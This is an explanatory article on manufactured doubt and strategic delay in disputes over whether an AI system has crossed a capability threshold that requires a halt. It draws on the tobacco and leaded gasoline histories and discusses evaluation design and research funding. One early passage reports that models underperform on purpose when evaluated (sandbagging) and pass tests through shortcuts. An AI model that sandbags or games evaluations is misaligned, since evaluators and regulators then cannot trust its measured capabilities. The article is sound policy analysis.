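# Manufactured doubt and strategic delay in disputes over whether AI has become dangerous enough to halt

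## Halting AI on disputed evidence, and what manufactured doubt means

Some proposals for controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would let developers, the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI systems, keep building more capable systems until one can do a specified dangerous thing. The proposals would then require a halt, meaning that the developer must stop training or developing an AI system until it has met stated conditions.

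Suppose several governments have signed an agreement of this kind, which requires development to stop when a system can do the work of an AI research team without human help. Testers report that a new system can. The developer and its government say the tests do not show this. Does training stop or continue while the parties argue? A disagreement like this, over whether a system has crossed a line they drew in advance, is a threshold dispute.

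No such agreement is in force as of December 2026, though developers now discuss the idea. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not.

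### Capability thresholds and the tests for them

A capability threshold is a written description of an AI ability that triggers a duty when a system reaches it. The duty may be to halt, but so far it has usually been milder. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, which trigger stronger security and deployment controls, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Lawmakers have often preferred thresholds based on computing power. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Such a count is easier to check than an ability, but it is only a proxy for it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that developers can now improve a model's performance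 by using more computing power when it answers, which a limit on training does not catch.

To check for an ability, testers start with an account of how it could lead to harm. They use this account to choose tasks that a system with the ability should manage, such as breaking into a practice computer network. They give the system instructions, tools and a budget of time and computing power, then score its attempts, often against the work of human experts. Finally, they infer from the score whether the system meets the written description, and two competent people can reach different conclusions.

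They can also disagree about the score itself. Tests are an indirect measure of real-world ability, because nobody can responsibly let a system help build a weapon to find out whether it would. Scores can be too high or too low. Bengio and colleagues describe models that pass multiple-choice tests by using shortcuts, which inflates their scores, and experiments in which models underperformed when they were being evaluated, which researchers call sandbagging. They also cite a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

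Results also depend on effort and tools. A system that fails with one attempt and no software may succeed with a hundred attempts and good tools, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success. It shows only that these testers, with this budget, did not get the system to do the task. The user's skill matters too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes industry thresholds for not making clear whether the user is a novice or an expert, and for comparing new models with older ones when the better comparison might be with people who have no AI. Tests can also stop measuring progress as systems improve. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic lowered its confidence in its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research, because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" and no longer registered improvement.

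The developer holds the system, knows what went into it and has seen the internal test results. Outsiders cannot simply build a copy and repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers also run internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledged that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories and promised to let outside evaluators work within the company.

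One such exercise has already produced a real threshold dispute, although no halt depended on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had by then crossed its own early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is useful only if it is set some way short of the danger, so a system can cross it and still be fairly safe. A halt tied to such a threshold will therefore sometimes stop a system that both sides consider low-risk, and a developer that objects to this has an honest complaint.

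*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, drew a stronger conclusion from her colleagues' work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her as writing that it "looks like" Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If people within one organization can read the same report differently, a developer that disagrees with its testers need not be acting in bad faith.

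### What the evidence shows, who must prove it, and who decides

Every threshold dispute involves three questions: what the evidence shows, who must prove what, and who decides and by when. Participants tend to treat them as one, which is a mistake, because a party can delay a decision by contesting any one of them while conceding the other two.

An agreement can appoint an assessment panel of experts to report what the evidence shows. A party that wants to keep developing AI can ask the panel for another round of tests, a larger sample, a different comparison or a new analysis of the old data. Each request may be sensible, given that the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. But each takes weeks, and there is no natural scientific point at which the requests end.

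The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter, and it can decide a case even when nobody disagrees about the facts. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other things, the evaluators objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey on which the company relied. Such a finding means that the company had not made its case, not that the risk was high. If the developer must show that its system is below the threshold, it loses on this finding, but if testers must show that the system is above the threshold, the finding has no consequences for the developer, which can wait for the testers to produce better evidence.

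If the parties have not agreed in advance who bears the burden of proof, they must argue about that first, which gives time to whichever side wants delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of evidence can block the rules that would produce the evidence, such as duties to disclose. Courts can partly remedy this with the adverse inference, a rule under which they may presume that evidence a party withholds counts against it. Under that rule, a developer no longer benefits from withholding its test results.

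The decision body is the group of governments or officials who decide what to do about the panel's report. In an international agreement, these would be the member states, the governments that are party to the treaty or joint project. A party can accept the science entirely and still delay the decision by asking for a postponement, disputing the agenda or withholding its consent where the rules require unanimity. How much this achieves depends on the default, meaning what happens if no decision is made by the deadline. If training continues by default, a decision body that doesn't meet or can't agree has in practice ruled for the developer. Some institutions use a reversed vote, in which the measure takes effect unless a set majority votes to stop it, so the side that wants to block a halt must assemble the majority. If an agreement has no deadline, the default is that things go on as they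 were.

### Manufactured doubt and strategic delay

Manufactured doubt is public doubt about evidence of harm, produced or paid for by an interested party to delay action. Public health researchers use the phrase somewhat more broadly. *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019), which compares five cases ranging from tobacco to sugar, applies it to efforts to obscure a product's harms "by manipulating science." These efforts are aimed mostly at officials and the public. Other scientists are harder to persuade, and a company does not need to convince them. In Pacific Standard's *The Doubt Makers*, David Michaels, an epidemiologist who had dealt with such campaigns while working in government, explained the aim: "The point is to establish controversy." Once there is a controversy, a company can keep arguing about the science so that the debate never reaches policy.

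Doubt alone is not a sign of manufactured doubt or strategic delay. Scientific American distinguishes the uncertainty in all science from the uncertainty that companies create by hiring researchers to attack unwelcome studies, and adds that regulators could not work at all if they had to wait for certainty. Doubt is manufactured because of its source and purpose, and it may still turn out to be correct.

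Strategic delay is using a dispute or a procedure to gain time, whether or not the party expects to win. Manufactured doubt is one way to do this. Other ways, such as filing an appeal the party knows is hopeless or insisting on consensus, involve no claim about science. Not all delay is strategic. Good testing is slow, and a panel is not stalling if it takes three months because the work requires that long.

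These are hard to tell apart from outside, partly because one statement can be both intellectual and politicized skepticism. Seth Baum drew this distinction in a 2018 paper, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* summarizes. Intellectual skepticism seeks a better understanding of the topic, while politicized skepticism is voiced in public to achieve some other outcome, such as keeping a regulator away. Baum did not treat the two as exclusive. For example, an engineer might sincerely think that a test exaggerates what a system can do and write a careful paper saying so. The employer might then send the paper to every member of the decision body a week before the vote. The same text would express the engineer's intellectual skepticism and serve the employer's political purpose.

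Baum's distinction therefore depends on purpose, which is hard to prove. A rule that penalized only insincere objections would require the panel to establish motive before it could proceed, giving the objecting party a fourth thing to dispute. A deadline avoids this problem because it treats honest objectors and stallers alike, but that is also a flaw, since an honest objector may need the time.

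### Why it can be enough to prolong the dispute

If AI development continues during the dispute, a developer that wants to keep going doesn't need to win the dispute, only to prolong it. Each month of argument allows another month of training, revenue and research, which the developer keeps even if it later loses. It will go on arguing for as long as it gains more from another month of development than it loses in fees, staff time and reputation. Once the rules are known, these gains and losses can be calculated. If development stops during the dispute, the developer wants a quick answer, and a competitor that would like to see it held up gains from every extra week. Every procedure leaves some advantage in delay, and its design determines who gets that advantage.

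AI makes this worse because the systems in dispute keep changing. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Even a cooperative review can fall behind. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's mid-July models on November 5, sixteen weeks later, and in the meantime Anthropic had issued the safety documentation for another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Nothing suggests that anyone was stalling. A developer that did want to stall could let the argument about one system continue until its successor had made the answer useless, then do the same with the successor.

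Tobacco, leaded gasoline and climate are the usual precedents because in each case an industry disputed evidence that a profitable product was harmful, and historians can now compare much of what companies told the public with what they knew. Casper and colleagues find a common "Deny and Delay Playbook" in several such disputes, in which the usual tactic is to call for more evidence before action. AI differs in ways that limit the comparison. A delay of months may matter as much as a delay of decades did elsewhere. Some developers are also warning of the danger themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that an effective slowdown would likely be a good thing. There is also no agreed record of past harm, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues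 quote, object that nobody has past data with which to calibrate a forecast of catastrophe from AI. Cigarette makers disputed the cause of illnesses that doctors could already count, whereas a developer that disputes a threshold is often arguing about a harm that has not happened. Its claim that the evidence is thin may therefore be accurate even when it makes the claim to gain time.

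## Paying for research that keeps the question open

A company that wants a scientific question to stay open can pay for research on it. Research costs more than a denial, but it gives officials a reason to wait. American cigarette makers did this for more than forty years, and lawsuits later forced them to release internal papers that show how.

### The tobacco companies' method

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's largest-circulation magazine, ran an article on the growing evidence that smoking caused cancer. The next year doctors at a New York cancer hospital showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumors. The heads of six large tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, met in December 1953, and decided to answer the findings with science of their own. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and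 Bruner, 2018) retells the story from the work of the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

In January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers. They said they believed their products were not harmful and accepted their customers' health as a responsibility above every other business consideration. They also announced that they would jointly fund research on smoking and health through the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Half a century later, their lawyers still maintained that the companies had meant these pledges and kept them.

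The committee hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. The same year, it sent a pamphlet on the "cigarette controversy" to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers, playing up the research that suited the companies and questioning the rest. Some of the work it paid for was sound. For example, it supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who argued convincingly, and correctly, that asbestos causes lung cancer. But every paper on asbestos also gave the companies another cause to point to when a smoker fell ill.

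The US government sued the companies in 1999. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) described a second way of choosing projects. A board of scientists handled the ordinary grants, but executives and lawyers directed other research separately. This work included "Special Projects" involving the companies' lawyers, several "special accounts" in the lawyers' names, and the preparation of witnesses. A funder can therefore leave a research body independent in most of its work and still control the part that matters to the funder.

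People in the tobacco industry wrote down their purpose. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, a line that Project Syndicate calls the perfect slogan for the campaign. Three years later Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the industry's lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, described using manufactured doubt as a means of strategic delay. He told the institute's president that the industry had followed a single "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. In the passage, which SourceWatch reproduces from the court's findings, Panzer said the strategy consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and included encouraging objective research.

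Kessler found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. She accepted that scientists had reached no consensus on smoking and disease between 1953 and 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes disease. She still counted the companies' campaign in those years as deception, because they publicly denied a link they had recognized in their own internal documents. The ruling matters for disputes about AI because it shows that a party can be right that the science is unsettled and still mislead people about what it knows.

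The penalties came late. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006), the court disbanded several of the industry's trade or research associations and required the companies to keep their litigation documents public for 15 years. One small company, Liggett, escaped liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The others also had to publish corrective statements. They appealed, and the statements did not run until 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

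### Industry ties and conclusions about passive smoking

By the 1980s the argument had moved on to passive smoking. For *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles published from 1980 to 1995. A review article sums up other researchers' studies, so authors writing at about the same time had much the same evidence to work from. Overall, 37% of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, but the share was 94% among those by authors with tobacco industry ties and 13% among the rest. When Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed, they found that only industry ties still predicted its conclusion.

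BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. This overstates the result, because 88 is a ratio of odds. Among authors with ties, about fifteen found no harm for every one who found harm, compared with about two for every thirteen among other authors. Dividing the first odds by the second gives a number in the nineties, which Barnes and Bero's adjustments bring to 88. In the everyday sense of "likely", authors with ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

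Later evidence went against them. In *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2015) reviewed 16 pooled analyses and found a significantly higher risk for eleven diseases or health problems, though not for eight others. But Barnes and Bero's numbers cannot show how the ties had their effect. Money may have changed what some authors thought, or the companies may equally have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and helped them to write more.

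A company can also use research without influencing its content. In June 1986 *The Times* of London reported a study under a headline that passive smoking posed "no significant danger", and said that the study involved more than 12,000 people. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, pointed out that the relevant comparison rested on 47 lung cancer patients. The researchers estimated that non-smokers married to smokers had 1.1 times the usual risk of lung cancer, but with so few patients the true figure could plausibly have been anything from 0.5 to 2.4. The study was too small to show a danger or to rule out a large one. The Tobacco Advisory Council, an industry-funded body, was using the newspaper report within days. Yet Peto and Doll noted in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986) that the same researchers had also pooled all the published studies and found an increase in risk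 of about 30%.

### How true results can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues built a computer simulation to find out how far this kind of selection can go. The simulated scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. They know the old one works half the time. The new one is somewhat better, but at first they don't know whether it is better or worse. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence in the new option. Those who favor it try it a fixed number of times per round and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. All the scientists then revise their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

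Policymakers in the simulation run no tests, start out skeptical of the new option, and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shares only those that happen to favor the old option with all the policymakers. Nobody fakes or hides anything, but under many settings the scientists come to agree on the truth while the policymakers become almost certain of the opposite.

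Chance supplies the propagandist's material. Take an AI system that really completes some dangerous task in 60% of its attempts, and suppose that an agreement sets its capability threshold at half. A test of *n* attempts misleads if the system succeeds in fewer than half of them. For an even *n*, the probability of this is the sum of

C(*n*, *i*) × 0.6<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.4<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>

for every *i* from 0 to *n*/2 − 1, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* attempts out of *n*. With 10 attempts the answer is about 17%, and with 100 it is about 2%. The table shows what happens when testers divide the same 1,000 attempts into studies of different sizes.

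| Attempts per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study misleads | Misleading studies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 17% | about 17 |
| 20 | 50 | 13% | about 6 |
| 50 | 20 | 6% | about 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 2% | about 0.2 |

The success rate across all 1,000 attempts is close to 60%, however the testers divided them, but the rate across only the 17 misleading small studies is about 36%. Each of those studies is accurate, and any competent scientist could defend every line of it.

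The policymakers can be misled even if they follow Bayes' rule. Suppose they are deciding whether the true success rate is 60% or 40%. A report of four successes in ten then exactly cancels a report of six in ten. If twenty scientists each run a ten-attempt study, about three of the studies will favor the wrong rate. A policymaker who hears about those three from the propagandist, and hears directly from two scientists with typical results, ends the round further from the truth.

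Weatherall and colleagues model this as a contest between scientists and a propagandist. Each round of research multiplies a policymaker's confidence in the truth, on average, by a factor above 1 for the scientists' influence and a factor below 1 for the propagandist's. If the product of the two factors is below 1, further rounds reduce policymakers' confidence in the truth. Calling for more studies can then do harm even if every new study is honest, especially if the studies are small.

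Policymakers do better if they listen to more of the scientists, if the difference they are looking for is large, and if each study is large. If they keep listening to the same few scientists, adding more to the field often just gives the propagandist more stray results. In another version, the propagandist also runs studies and publishes only the favorable ones. The propagandist then does best by making each study as small as possible. At the extreme, that means running 1,000 studies of one attempt each and reporting only the failures. Weatherall and colleagues think that sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, because it is cheap and hard to detect. When they replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result from each side for balance, the policymakers still reached the truth, but much more slowly.

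The simulated policymakers, however, take every result at face value and do not account for the propagandist sharing only one kind of result. A real official might well question this. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that officials could discount for selection, but did not test this. They did test a version in which policymakers count a study only once, even if they hear of it from two people. This weakened the propagandist but left the pattern much the same. A simulation also cannot establish how much of the delay over tobacco came from selected research. Smoking was popular, including among doctors and legislators, and tobacco companies gave money to politicians.

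Both sides of a dispute over whether an AI system is dangerous enough to halt can also select which results to share. A competitor that wanted a rival's system halted could share only the runs in which the system did something alarming.

### Industry money in AI research

AI companies pay for a great deal of the research on AI. Casper and colleagues cite an earlier survey, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, in which a large majority of the computer science faculty examined had at some time worked for a big technology company or received money from one. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

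Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, examined how often researchers disclose this funding. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but a search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's support. The first figure is a count of people and the second a count of papers, so comparing them does not show how often funding goes undisclosed. Most of the article's examples also concern social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues guess that many researchers consider the money irrelevant to their work, and do not think they are hiding it on purpose.

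Company money can skew research without corrupting any scientist. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to give results the company likes, and then doesn't interfere. The scientists it funds publish more, win promotion, and go on to edit journals and review papers. Drug companies did something similar with medicines for irregular heartbeat, funding researchers whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. Weatherall and colleagues add that those studies measured heart rhythm, while later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs were killing patients. An AI developer could similarly fund groups that test systems with few attempts and basic tools, and every group could report its results honestly.

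It is harder to say how far AI companies have used such influence on policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) collected informed opinion for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewing 17 experts on AI policy. Ten of them named influence over academic research as one of the industry's channels for shaping policy. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study from Trinity College Dublin, the University of Edinburgh and other universities. It lists 27 patterns of corporate influence, such as lobbying, sponsoring research and playing down risks, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

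The University of Edinburgh announced in *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* that AI companies use techniques similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The study supports this only loosely. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. A company can make both arguments while accepting every finding about the risks, so neither is manufactured doubt.

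The count of 249 also depends on how the articles were chosen and coded. Researchers had collected 25 of them for their relevance to the topic, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Two people coded each article separately. Before discussing their differences, they agreed exactly on 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common on 35. They then settled on shared labels. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure whether lobbying or any other pattern changed a regulation.

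Public comments show more directly what companies tell regulators. US agencies must invite written comments before they adopt most rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses mostly cited websites. These findings are nearly the opposite of one concern about the process, that companies overwhelm officials with technical material nobody else can match. Businesses were also not unusual in citing their own work, and 38 organizations of various kinds accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

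This counts against the idea that AI companies flood the comment process with science, but they could still use research in other ways. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, so firms may leave the documented argument to them. Tran and colleagues left out reports attached to comments and did not examine the contents of cited websites, which could include companies' technical reports. The most important limit is that the tobacco method depended on which studies people saw, which a count of citations cannot show. Earlier research on US tobacco rules, which Tran and colleagues mention, did look at the kind of source and found that opponents relied more on work that had not passed peer review or that came from people with a conflict of interest.

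None of this research proves intent. In the tobacco case the proof came from memos like Panzer's, which outsiders obtained only through lawsuits. The studies of AI rest on news stories, interviews, funding records and public comments. They show that companies have the means and the incentive to shape the research, and that some make familiar arguments against regulation, but not that any AI developer has paid for research in order to put off a decision. The lack of such proof is only weakly reassuring, since outsiders could not have proved it of the tobacco companies before the lawsuits either. Still, it would be wrong for now to call all industry-funded AI research manufactured doubt.

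### Rules that limit the method

Disclosing funding is the mildest remedy, but authors often fail to do it. Three quarters of the passive smoking reviews did not say who had paid for them, according to BMJ. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, reviewed a book arguing that passive smoking was harmless and complained that it did not disclose its author's consulting work for the tobacco industry. In AI, Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen authors of an article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy had company ties it did not list. A later note stated that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name those affiliations.

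Better enforcement of disclosure rules would help readers judge a paper, but it wouldn't stop a company from selectively circulating independent studies, which have no industry funding to disclose. Some journals go further. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* (Iso, Matsuo and colleagues, 2018) announced that the journal would no longer consider research funded by the tobacco industry. An assessment panel for AI could hardly copy that rule, because it would exclude the developer's own tests, which may be the only ones run on an unreleased system.

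A stronger rule would address selection directly by making testers register each test in advance and hand over the result of every run. In the example above, the panel would receive all 100 small studies, combine them and get about 60%. A developer could still quote the 17 that suited it, but the panel would know what the developer had left out. If the details of a test would help someone misuse the system, testers could give them only to the panel. Setting a minimum number of attempts would also help, for the reason shown in the table.

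Registration has been less reliable in practice than it sounds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a registered project by Meta and academic researchers on the 2020 US election, in which one study disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study, and reviewers did not know this when they approved the paper. A company can also look at its data privately before it registers anything, so the rule works only if it also covers internal runs, including those with results the company would rather withhold.

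Registration also doesn't fix a test designed to answer the wrong question. In the 1990s the tobacco company RJ Reynolds started and largely controlled a study of smoke exposure in 16 US cities, as part of an industry plan to block a federal standard for workplaces. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, explain that the study mixed workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. The researchers could have registered that design in advance and followed it exactly. An AI panel would therefore need a say in how testers design a test, as well as a record of what they did.

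Pooled funding, in which several companies pay into a common fund, is meant to keep the payers from influencing the results. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee was funded this way and had a distinguished director and a board of scientists, but it failed as a safeguard because the companies had set it up for their own purposes and also had separate projects run through their lawyers. A fund for AI testing would need compulsory contributions, so that no developer could punish an unwelcome finding by leaving, and the payers could have no part in appointing its staff or choosing its projects. The agreement would also have to give the fund's testers a right of access to unreleased systems, because otherwise each developer would still decide who may examine its own.

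The strictest model comes from the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005. Article 5.3 requires member governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests, in accordance with national law. Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise governments to meet the industry only when strictly necessary, to hold those meetings openly, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary codes offered in place of law. Unlike disclosure, these measures protect the body making the decision as well as the scientific record. However, the reference to national law leaves room for weak compliance, and the guidelines are only advisory.

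The treaty article rests on the view that the tobacco industry's interests and public health cannot be reconciled. Few governments see AI that way, and many are trying to promote it. A health ministry can also learn that smoking kills without a cigarette company's help, whereas an AI panel needs the developer to provide the system, the records and often the engineers who understand them. An AI agreement could still borrow the separation of roles. Developers would have to supply evidence and could argue about it on the record, but they would have no seat on the panel, no financial ties to its members and no private meetings with the decision body. Birhane and colleagues point to similar proposals from tobacco research for binding rules on contact between government and industry. Under the treaty's guidelines, governments should also treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other. An AI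 agreement would need the same provision, because a member state that owns or subsidizes a developer has much the same reason as the developer to keep the question open.

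## Demanding proof of harm before acting

Doubt about whether a product is harmful helps its maker only if the burden of proof is on those who say it is. In the United States in the 1920s, a company did not need approval from any federal agency to sell a new fuel additive, and it could keep selling it until someone showed that it was harmful. The makers of leaded gasoline defended that arrangement for fifty years, and opponents of AI regulation have since made similar arguments.

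### Leaded gasoline

In 1921 chemists at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead in gasoline prevented knock, in which fuel explodes too early and wastes power. Sales began in 1923 under the name "Ethyl", which did not mention lead. By 1924 workers at the plants that made the additive were hallucinating, and some died in straitjackets. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reports 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 men who became psychotic. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that five of the dead had worked at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey.

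The manufacturers stopped distributing the lead additive in May 1925. Two weeks later, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming held a conference on its health risks, which Nriagu (1998) describes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*. Cumming told the participants that no federal law would let the Public Health Service act even if the additive proved harmful. Everyone agreed that the factory deaths had to stop, and the Ethyl Corporation promised to make the plants safe. The remaining question was what lead from exhaust pipes would do to the public over many years. The critics, who included professors from Yale and Harvard, had little evidence on this. Most of the data came from the companies or from government studies they had sponsored.

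Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised Ethyl, then said the company would stop distribution at once if anyone could show an "actual hazard" to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard so useful a material "on the basis of opinion." The medical director of a New York hospital proposed the opposite rule. Because leaded gasoline was under suspicion, he said, it should stay off the market until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous. Neither side could prove its case, so the choice of rule decided the matter, and Kehoe's rule prevailed.

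At the conference's request, Cumming appointed a committee of seven experts, who reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban. They also warned that wider use might create conditions very different from those they had studied, and that lead stored slowly in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. Sales resumed in June. The committee had wanted the investigation to continue, but the Public Health Service would not pay for it and, on Kehoe's advice, left further research to the industry.

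Drawing on the work of Alan Loeb, Nriagu explains why the offer suited Ethyl so well. The company would go on selling leaded gasoline until someone proved it dangerous. Even if it was dangerous, proof would take a long time, and the public would carry the risk in the meantime. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, gave a month before the conference. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

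Kehoe also controlled most of the research that might have forced Ethyl to keep its promise. The industry built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, paid all but one dollar of his annual salary, and financed most of his work. Needleman writes that there was almost no other money for lead research over the next fifty years. The lead industry relied mainly on Kehoe, while the tobacco companies later spread their funding over many scientists.

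Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body and harmless below a certain level. As evidence he cited workers at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive but still had lead in their blood. When critics objected that the plant had contaminated these men too, he tested villagers outside Mexico City and found lead in them as well. But the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead, so they were not an unexposed comparison group either.

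Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found the mistake while trying to measure the age of the Earth. Stray lead kept getting into his samples, so he built an ultraclean laboratory, and then saw that other laboratories' measurements were contaminated. In a 1965 paper, Patterson estimated that Americans carried as much as 100 times the lead of their preindustrial ancestors, according to Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*. The levels that Kehoe called normal were common at the time but far higher than preindustrial levels.

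Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and advised publishing it so that readers could see how little Patterson knew about biology. Patterson said that visitors from Ethyl then offered him money for research that would support their side, and that he lectured them on the harm they were doing. Afterwards neither the Public Health Service nor the American Petroleum Institute renewed his research contract. Asked at a Senate committee hearing in 1966 whether he was certain that lower levels of lead did no harm, Kehoe replied that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive."

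Americans' blood lead fell steeply after the government began restricting leaded fuel. According to CDC's *Blood Lead Levels*, the average fell by 78%, to 2.8 micrograms per deciliter, between national surveys in 1976–1980 and 1988–1991. The share of children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms per deciliter fell from 88.2% to 8.9%. The amount of lead in American gasoline fell by 99.8% from 1976 to 1990. Manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans over roughly the same period, so gasoline does not account for the whole improvement. But Angrand and colleagues found that blood lead fell along with lead in gasoline in most of the places they reviewed worldwide. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars, in July 2021, according to Chemistry World.

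Bridbord and Hanson (2009) write in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* that researchers could not have identified the harm lead does at low levels until the phase-out was under way. Before then, virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, so there was no low-exposure group to compare them with. This further weakens Kehoe's offer, because some of the proof the industry demanded before any restriction could not be obtained until lead had been restricted.

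### How the rule changed

In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare." Bridbord and Hanson, then early in their careers, drafted the lead regulation. The agency proposed limits in 1972, met heavy criticism, changed its reasoning and proposed them again in 1973. An environmental group then won a court order giving the agency thirty days to decide. In November 1973 the EPA told refiners to reduce the lead in their gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

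A separate regulation already required lead-free fuel for new cars, because lead ruined their catalytic converters. Leaded gasoline would have declined anyway as old cars left the road, so the health regulation caused only part of the fall in blood lead.

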